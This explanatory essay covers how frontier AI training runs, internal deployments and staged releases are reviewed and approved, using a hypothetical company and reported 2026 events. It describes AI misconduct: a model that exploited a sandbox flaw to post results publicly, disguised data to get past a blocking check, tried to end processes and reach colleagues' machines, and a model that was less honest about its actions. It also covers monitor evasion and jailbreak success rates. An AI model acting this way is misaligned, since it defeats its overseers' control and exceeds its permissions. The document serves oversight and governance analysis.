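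The safety case connects this evidence to a conclusion. Most writing on safety cases has concerned finished products. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats them as arguments about deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied them to development, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case for a training run concerns the company's own cluster and has a narrower claim, that the run will not cause severe harm before the next checkpoint, given the machines and monitoring used.

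*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the documentation OpenAI wants for three layers of protection. The table restates each layer as a claim that a reviewer can test and adds a way it could fail.

| Claim | Evidence under OpenAI's guidelines | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward bad behaviour | People and software review the training data, repair tasks that a model can win by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests | The model cheats in a way that nobody looked for |
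| The model cannot get out | Engineers harden the sandboxes and the systems beneath them, and test teams attack both continually | The model finds a flaw that the test teams missed |
| Staff would notice in time | Live monitoring, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and a deadline for answering urgent alerts | The model conceals its intentions, or nobody answers |

A reviewer should ask what could defeat several layers at once before multiplying their failure rates. If each of the three layers failed once in 100 runs and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a million runs. But the failures are related, since a model good enough at hacking to leave its sandbox may also be able to disable the monitor. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz has a similar worry about arguments that list risks. He calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational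 list but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### The challenge and the decision

Under the guidelines, a second person writes a dissent report once the safety case is finished. They look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk independently, and the training team must reply. The report's author can assume that the run has ended in disaster and explain how. This makes it easier to criticise colleagues because the task requires finding fault.

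A dissent report still requires employees who are not afraid to object. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a disputed event. If they are right about the effect, a dissent report could become a formality even if the company fully complies with the rule.

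The safety case and the dissent then go to three senior leaders, whom 卜 lists as the head (or a vice-president) of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. 卜 reports that any one of them can veto the run. This rule is stricter than the 2025 Preparedness Framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group only recommends. If each leader independently had a 40 per cent chance of catching a given flaw, at least one would catch it 78 per cent of the time. The real figure is lower because they read the same file and work for the same company. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power does not rest with one level of management. More vetoes also mean that more safe runs are blocked by mistake. If each holder wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe runs, three independent holders block about 14 per cent.

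The senior leader in charge of a run would be personally accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. Naming one person prevents responsibility from being spread across a committee until nobody is accountable. But it also gives that person a reason to classify an incident as minor, so someone else should make that decision. The guidelines would let the board's Safety and Security Committee review the safety case and give auditors enough access to test whether its argument holds.

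### Checkpoints and halts

A checkpoint is a planned evaluation of the model partway through a training run. Engineers save a copy of the weights, test it and compare the results with the forecast. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such tests in early company policies, along with conditions for halting development.

Spacing the tests is the difficult part. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first version of OpenAI's framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective computing power doubled. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more operations. Suppose Heron 2's pretraining lasts 100 days at a steady rate, with no change of method. By day 20 it has used as much computing power as Heron did, and that amount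 doubles by day 40 and again by day 80. The longest gap between tests therefore falls late in the run, when the model is most capable. Marlow would do better to keep the doubling rule and also test every ten days after day 40.

The halting rules need to be in place before the run starts, because afterwards the team can see what each stop would set back and wants to avoid it. The first two rules below come from OpenAI's guidelines, and the others are rules Marlow might add.

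| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit | The run pauses automatically |
| Someone finds a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case | The company at once begins its plan for pausing every run affected |
| A checkpoint result falls above the forecast range | The run pauses until reviewers accept a revised forecast and safety case |
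| Marlow finds signs that someone has copied the weights | The run pauses and Marlow closes outside connections |
| The team wants a new tool or more computing power | The original run may go on, but the change needs its own approval |

The first rule treats an unanswered alert as a "stop". Otherwise a run would be least supervised when the person on call is asleep. But the rule works only if alerts are rare enough to answer. Suppose a model attempts a million tasks a day and ten of the attempts are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless attempt in a thousand, would raise about 1,009 alerts a day. If every unanswered alert stopped the run, it would make little progress. OpenAI restricts the automatic pause to priority alerts, so the software or person ranking the alerts effectively determines when training stops. An outside checker should test the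 ranking as carefully as it tests the monitor.

### What OpenAI does and what it proposes

OpenAI phrased the September guidelines as recommendations. It wrote that structured documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues, described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. 卜 reports that the company was implementing the recommendations internally and expected to revise them over the following weeks. OpenAI was therefore still introducing the individual vetoes and the automatic pause, and an outsider could not assume that any particular run had followed them.

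By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. These are the company's descriptions of its own conduct, and they do not show that the safety cases are as rigorous as it intended.

The September guidelines apply to every frontier RL run, which is a large change from OpenAI's 2025 framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development only for models with Critical capability. The September guidelines followed two pauses in OpenAI's training, in August and September. The August announcement cited early evidence that Astra might reach the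 Critical level in cybersecurity.

### Approval by a regulator

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for regulating frontier AI, would require developers to get approval from a public regulator before a large training run. The regulator would monitor the run at checkpoints and could force a pause, while the developer would revise its forecasts as results came in. Deployment would require a second approval.

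The steps resemble OpenAI's, but the people taking them have different interests and knowledge. OpenAI's veto holders work for a company that loses money while a run is idle. A regulator does not bear that loss, so it will find it easier to refuse, including when it should not. It also knows less about the run than the team does, which makes the revised forecast more important in a public system than in a company. If Marlow has told the regulator to expect 45 to 60 per cent on the security tasks and a checkpoint scores 68, the regulator learns that it based its approval on a mistaken forecast, even if none of its staff could have designed the test.

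Another proposal, from 2025, would introduce public control gradually, starting with prior notice, then adding risk assessment and finally approval. Notice, of the kind Belfield proposed, requires some paperwork from a company and lets officials practise reviewing files before they have to rule on any. A compulsory risk assessment also creates a record that a court can later compare with what happened. The gradual approach would avoid giving an agency a veto before it knows how to use it. However, the riskiest runs may take place while the agency is still learning.

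Companies disagree about how much control regulators should have over training. Amodei wants a law under which regulators could block it. OpenAI's proposal for international technical standards is more cautious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that, according to the company, the standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. A standard without an approval requirement can still help insurers, courts and customers recognize careful practice, but developers would not need permission to start training.

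### Judging a model that does not exist yet

Aviation regulators certify a new type of aircraft after test pilots have flown prototypes. A full prototype of Heron 2 would be the trained model itself, so the quality of the decision to approve its training run depends on what people can predict.

They can predict one thing well, which is the model's average error in predicting text, called its loss. Developers train a series of small models, plot the loss against the computing power used, and extend the curve. A common form is

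L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the computing power, E the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b numbers fitted to the small runs. Suppose the removable part is 1.00 in the smallest run, 0.80 in one ten times larger and 0.64 in one ten times larger again. Each tenfold increase cuts it by a fifth, so the next should give about 0.51. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted that model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted results on a set of programming problems, but it reported that some capabilities remained hard to forecast.

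Smooth improvement on individual steps can produce sudden improvement on long tasks. Suppose an attack on a computer network has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack in 12 per cent of attempts. At 97 per cent per step it completes 54 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. The reviewer is concerned with the whole attack, and a forecaster who is off by two percentage points on a single step may be off by nearly 30 on the attack.

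Behaviour is even harder to forecast than skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. While employees were using it under monitoring, it did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. Once, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. The new model's greater persistence is useful in long tasks, but a forecast of test scores would not have covered it. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance. Since tests on the finished model missed this behaviour, a forecast written before training would probably have missed it too.

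A reviewer cannot assume that a new model will behave at least as well as its predecessor. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without permission, and OpenAI decided not to release it.

Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that the researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If the estimate is right, progress that a forecaster would expect to take twelve months at the old rate would take about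 six.

Despite this evidence, forecasts are good enough to show how strong the protection must be, provided the company prepares for the upper end of the range, but they are too weak to justify approving a whole run based on the application alone. A sensible approver would let Marlow train only to the first checkpoint, then test the model and reconsider.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

A company can withhold approval from its own training run before it starts, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 and said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

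*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect the availability of existing models. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to projects focused on alignment and related work. This transfer may matter more than the delay itself, because a company that only waited six weeks would start the same run with the same defences.

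Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. WPXI reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The paragraph announcing the delay gives two aims and a month, but no test that the security or the alignment must pass. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders will have little way to tell whether the company met its standard or was just unwilling to wait longer.

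It is also hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic gave anything up by pausing pretraining. In a LessWrong discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pretence after so public a statement. A third pointed to the staff transfers as a real sacrifice. Neither reply settles the matter, because whistleblowers are a last resort and a company can move staff for several reasons. Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have treated it as bad news, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

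Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to provide, would give a better answer. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei wants such evaluators to assess whether a company follows its safety practices and to examine alignment during training. To check the delay, an evaluator would need the training schedule as it stood before the decision, records of the computing cluster's activity in December, and the security work completed by January. The schedule is the most important because without it nobody can distinguish a postponed run from one that was always due in January.

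The evaluator must also be free to publish the answer. In OpenAI's parallel programme, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the research group Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under such terms, the evaluator would need the dated document, not just a conversation about the original schedule.

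### Capability thresholds that rivals could share

If a company delays alone, its competitors may overtake it. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a proposal meant to address this problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as confidence in safety grows. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. A careful company would give up less by meeting these requirements if its rivals had to meet them too.

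OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Cheating is easier to detect, for example, if the model writes "I will cheat here" in its working notes. OpenAI says monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. Korbak and colleagues mention that one of them had been investigating a fall in monitorability in Astra-class models. Under the September guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If graders penalised bad intentions in that reasoning, the model could learn to stop writing them down.

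To tell when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Loss has advantages for a shared rule because it takes little compute to measure, changes smoothly and is the quantity that developers forecast best. A regulator could know months ahead roughly when a pretraining run would reach a loss threshold.

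Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are difficult to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. One cause is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Marlow and a rival test their models on the same 4,000 characters, and both models assign the whole passage the same probability.

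| | Marlow | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total loss | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average loss per token | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Average loss per character | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models predict equally well, yet a threshold at a perplexity of 8 would stop Marlow and let its rival continue. Marlow could also escape the threshold by switching to longer tokens. Measuring the loss per character fixes this, but a company may still have trained on the test passage or chosen an easier one. OpenAI has published how its own models' perplexity changed over time, but InfoCom reports that the values come from internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. An independent body could solve most of these problems by keeping a secret collection of new text and running every company's model on it.

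Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity fails to capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and choosing different text would not fix this. Perplexity also measures little of what a model learns in RL, which rewards completing tasks rather than predicting text. Two models could have the same perplexity after pretraining, and one could then spend months learning to break into computers. A perplexity threshold could therefore serve as an approval point for pretraining, but RL runs would need thresholds based on tests of what the model can do.

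The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would lie, what evidence would be enough to pass it, who would enforce the limits, and what role governments would have. Until someone answers those questions, each company will keep deciding for itself whether its next run may start.

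## Approving a model for use inside the company

When Heron 2 finishes training, Marlow's engineers are its first users. They want it in their coding tools by Monday, and the public release is four months away. If Marlow reviews the model only before that release, Heron 2 will already have worked on the company's systems for four months.

Suppose the engineers merge 1,000 changes to the company's code each week and Heron 2 writes 80 per cent of them. That share is realistic, since Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts Claude's share of Anthropic's internal code at over 80 per cent in June 2026. Heron 2 would write 13,600 changes in 17 weeks. If the release review then found that Heron 2 sometimes plants errors, checking every change for 20 minutes would take one person more than 4,500 hours, or over two years of work. Some of the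 changes would be in the software that trains and tests Heron 3.

### Risks that begin before release

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect companies to keep some of their most capable systems internal, possibly for as long as the systems are in use, because using them to automate the companies' own research may be worth more than selling access. A review required only before public release would not examine a model that is never released.

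Transformer describes several ways internal use can go wrong. Staff sometimes work with versions of a model that lack the usual refusals, which a malicious employee could use to mount a cyberattack or steal the weights. An intruder in the company's systems could do the same. The model itself could sabotage research by altering numbers, burying results or steering researchers towards dead ends. This would be hard to recognise, since honest research also produces wrong numbers and dead ends.

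Using a model inside the company can also harm people outside it, who have not agreed to use the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to an aircraft on a test flight crashing into people on the ground.

### OpenAI's three stages

Internal deployment is the second of three stages that OpenAI set out on 18 November 2026, with a safety review before and after it. OpenAI uses several layers of protection at every stage, but relies on different ones as the model gains access.

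| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed systems | Sandboxing, security and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, where staff allow it | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' own computers and data, for example through the coding agent Codex | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

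The move from research to internal deployment is the harder one to review. During research, OpenAI does not fully trust the model's alignment, so it uses a sandbox to compensate. Once staff start using the model, the company loosens many of the sandbox's restrictions and has to rely more on the model behaving well. But most of the evidence about its behaviour comes from the sandbox, and if the model has never had a live internet connection, that evidence does not show whether it would misuse one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says a central research question is how well such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations.

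Monitoring has to address part of that uncertainty. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. According to IT之家, it watches mainly for models that bypass security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. Business Today reports that probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review a whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in.

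Where OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal models, the company may approve a model for internal use if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, with a margin for error. It must also document why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. A reviewer can use these conditions to tell when an approval has expired. For example, if Marlow approves Heron 2 because a monitor can read its reasoning, the approval should lapse when Heron 2 stops writing its reasoning down.

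A company can also build approval into the software that runs its models. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes the Control Room, a system OpenAI uses in its research infrastructure. Every task has its own identifier, and the software must get permission from the Control Room before the model produces output. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models produce nothing until it recovers. If Marlow had a similar system for staff tools, the model would not run for an engineer who forgot to seek approval.

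### A model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model is a rare public record of a full cycle of internal review. The company first gave the model to a limited group of staff and monitored their use. Besides the unauthorised GitHub post described earlier, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing so to get past the check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a check that examined one action at a time could miss the pattern.

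OpenAI paused access, but it could not reverse everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the public competition had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post only described a better way to train a small language model. If it had contained customer data, people would have read that too before OpenAI closed the post.

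The company then turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can suspend it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its report.

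The replay is good evidence that the new safeguards help against failures OpenAI already knew about. It is much weaker evidence about other failures, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing the known ones, and the replay set could not include failures nobody had noticed. OpenAI also warns that a replayed session may not reproduce the original behavior, partly by chance and partly because OpenAI cannot recreate the setting exactly. When the model behaves well in a replay, the monitor has nothing to catch, so there may have been fewer tests of the monitor than replays.

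OpenAI published neither the number of replays nor the share of bad actions caught. Even a perfect result on a small set would leave a lot of doubt. A monitor that catches 20 bad actions out of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The severity grades also deserve a second review, because the decision to restore access was based partly on them. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines. A reviewer who graded the model's attempts rather than their outcomes might have rated both cases as more severe.

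When the new monitor suspends a session, the user may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This keeps a cautious monitor from stopping too much ordinary work. However, the user wants the task finished, so Marlow would have a second person decide on any serious alarm.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the day after it published this account. The attack began in a test of hacking ability that used versions of models without guardrails, whereas staff were using the restored model for ordinary work. Approving a model for one internal setting does not cover the others, so a reviewer should ask for a list of every place in the company where the model runs, including test systems.

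### Opening access in steps

Under the sorting procedure described earlier, Marlow needs an outside check before using a dangerous model internally. It can still open access gradually. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Stix and colleagues recommend levels of access based on need, a team to supervise internal use and a separate board to oversee it. They also want companies to give selected staff and government agencies a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins.

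Marlow might open access to Heron 2 as follows.

| Step | What Heron 2 may do | What reviewers need before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work for ten testers on copies of code, with no network | An explanation of every attempt to pass a limit |
| 2 | Propose code changes to 50 engineers, who decide whether to merge them | Evidence that the monitor catches misconduct staged by a test team |
| 3 | Use Slack, code and selected live systems for all staff | A record of use long enough to include the longest tasks staff will assign |
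| 4 | Help to train, test or monitor Heron 3 | Nothing further, but the approval has an end date |

The staged misconduct in step 2 matters because a monitor that raises no alerts may mean either that the model behaves well or that the monitor does not work. Step 4 needs its own approval because an error there can remain in Heron 3 after Marlow has withdrawn Heron 2. Each approval should name the version of the model, its tools and the person who can withdraw access.

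It is hard to find an impartial reviewer inside Marlow, because every engineer who would use Heron 2 gains from having a better tool. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Apollo will publish a report covering internal deployment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

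### Waiting before a model works on its successor

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait at step 4 for frontier-advancing models. The wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so staff may use a new model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to the plan, a qualified agency could extend that wait.

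Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants the wait to slow the use of models to build better models, and to give people time to study each model. It may serve one of these purposes better than the other.

The wait slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the old model lets them work at s₀ times their unaided speed and the new one at s₁ times, a wait of w days sets them back by

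w × (1 − s₀ ÷ s₁) days.

Suppose researchers work twice as fast with Heron as they would unaided, and would work 2.3 times as fast with Heron 2. A 60-day wait to use Heron 2 would then delay research by about 8 days, and a 14-day wait by about 2. If Heron 2 would instead make them 4 times as fast, the 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days. The wait therefore delays research most after a large jump in capability, which is also when reviewers have the most to learn.

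Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed itself up. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability, by a total of 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and both delays are much shorter than that. The exact figures deserve little trust, since nobody has observed AI research at the speeds the model describes, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

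By the same arithmetic, the wait is cheap. Delay costs Marlow $2 million a day, so losing two days of progress costs about $4 million, compared with $28 million if all work stopped for two weeks. A long wait loses more progress when the new model is a large improvement. If the model would double research speed, a 90-day wait loses 45 days of progress, slightly more than the six weeks that Amodei called "very substantial". A company that waited alone would fall that far behind its rivals with each such model, which may be why Amodei wants a law requiring the longer wait.

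### What reviewers can learn in that time

Two weeks is long enough to run a fixed set of tests and compare the new model with the old one. OpenAI's study of its own tests suggests that such comparisons are informative, because models that scored better on the tests generally behaved better in production. However, OpenAI was surprised to find that some models that often reason about what a test is meant to check respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases. A test may therefore show that Heron 2 is more obedient than Heron without showing how often Heron 2 will disobey in production.

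Observed use can improve the estimate of the rate. Staff can use the model for safety work during the wait, because that work is exempt, and monitor what happens. Suppose Heron 2 completes 1,000 such sessions a day without misbehaving. A common rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.

| Length of wait | Clean sessions | Failure rate probably below | Failures that could still occur in 100,000 later sessions |
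|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 21 |
| 60 days | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 3 |

These limits hold only if the monitor detects every failure and later work resembles the work in the sample. The second condition is doubtful, because capability research gives a model different tasks and tools. A 14-day wait is also too short to reveal how a model behaves in the third week of a task.

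Outside assessments need even more time. Apollo plans to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, so even 90 days would be too short for a project of that size. Assessors could start earlier by examining copies of the model saved during training, which OpenAI lets its assessors use. Without that head start, they could do little more than first tests in 14 days.

A waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whatever the reviewers have found. Marlow would make that date an approval point, when reviewers either agree to the model's use in research or state what evidence is missing.

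### Who decides what counts as safety work

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety work. OpenAI's repair of its long-running model shows how hard the two are to separate. Training the model to remember instructions made it safer, because it was less likely to overstep them, but remembering instructions also makes a model more capable at long tasks.

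Marlow could sort the work by where the results go. During the wait, nothing that Heron 2 produces may enter the code, data or settings used to train a more capable model, whatever the purpose of the work. This rule would block some useful safety research, but an outside evaluator could check compliance from records without judging anyone's intentions. The evaluator could also read a random sample of the exempt sessions.

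The exemption for safety work also creates a risk, because that work includes building the tests and monitors used to evaluate later models. A model that hasn't been fully examined may therefore start work where sabotage would do the most damage. Marlow could let Heron 2 suggest changes to a monitor but have a person, helped by the already approved Heron, check each change before it takes effect.

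Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, and that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect them from competition. A fixed legal wait addresses part of this objection because it leaves officials little to decide, but an agency that can extend the wait without limit can in effect forbid a model's use in research. A statute could limit the number of extensions and require the agency to state what it had found.

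### What the law requires

In 2025, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines putting an AI system into service to include supplying it for the company's own use in the Union. A regulator might argue for these readings, and a company could contest them.

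California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the duties that depend on deployment do not begin when staff start using the model. But the act also requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. OpenAI's compliance document covers internal use only in part, and so appears narrower than the act's wording.

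European law is less clear. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and the act exempts research, testing and development before then. Its preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same passage says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a company and the European Commission could disagree about whether the exclusion covers such a model when only the company's staff use it.

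A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 may show how far existing American law extends. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No customer was using the models that carried out that attack. A judgment could make companies more careful with internal models, but it would come long after staff had begun using them. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a company to get a public body's permission before giving a new model to its own staff.

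## Approving each stage of a release

In a staged release, a company gives a model to larger and larger groups, and someone decides before each step whether to continue. OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a small version in February and withheld the largest because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Over the next nine months it released the larger versions, having found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI staged this release by model size, and it could not recall the weights of any version once they were published. A company that keeps its weights private can instead expand access to a single model in stages and revoke that access if something goes wrong.

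### Planning the stages

Marlow plans to release Heron 2 publicly in ten weeks. It writes the whole release plan before taking the first step, as it does for a training run.

| Stage | Who gets access | What they can use | Shortest stay | What reviewers need before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six outside test teams | Everything, with safeguards on and then off | 4 weeks | A fix or a written answer for every serious finding |
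| 2 | 40 selected firms | Everything except the strongest hacking functions | 4 weeks and 300,000 sessions | No unexplained serious event, and proof that the monitor catches staged attacks |
| 3 | 2 per cent of paying customers, chosen at random | Same as stage 2 | 15 days and 3 million sessions | Rates of misuse and false alarms within the forecast |
| 4 | Anyone with an account | Same as stage 2 | No limit | A new application for each restricted function |

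Under the sorting procedure, the first three stages need an outside check and the last needs outside consent. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* separates the evidence for a deployment decision into a report on what the model can do and a report on how well the safeguards work. Marlow should also keep the two reports separate, because either can change while the other stays the same. For example, a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) makes the safeguards report out of date without making Heron 2 more capable.

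The plan sets a minimum number of days as well as sessions because some problems take time to appear. Attackers need days to find a weakness and tell each other about it, and a customer may not notice a break-in for weeks.

Under the plan, Marlow will hold a stage, admitting nobody new, if alerts have gone unread for two days or if someone reports a serious event that staff cannot yet explain. It will reverse a stage, taking access away from people who have it, if a user has caused serious harm with Heron 2's help, or if a safeguard named in the approval has failed and the repair will take more than a day. The duty officer can do either immediately, but the reviewers who approved the stage must agree before it reopens.

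A release becomes harder to reverse with each stage. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that universities, health systems and banks now depend on models that somebody could switch off without warning. Marlow can make a reversal less disruptive by keeping the older Heron running and rehearsing the switch back to it during stage 2, when it would affect only 40 firms.

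### Restricting functions as well as groups

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave different groups different functions. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. In one expert-led test against a hardened browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

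OpenAI had already used Astra internally for weeks when it gave access to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement, which promised access to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". OpenAI released the most advanced hacking functions more slowly. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

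This arrangement gave most customers a useful model while limiting its most dangerous functions to a few people. But everyone is using a model that has the underlying skill, so the restriction is only as strong as the safeguards around those functions. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, a person who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. Attempts are not independent in practice, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account reviews to catch people who keep trying. Still, a reviewer should ask how many attempts a determined attacker needs, which the refusal rate for single requests does not measure.

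OpenAI warned that its checks could also slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A release plan therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on misuse, or the company will face pressure to loosen the safeguards when users complain.

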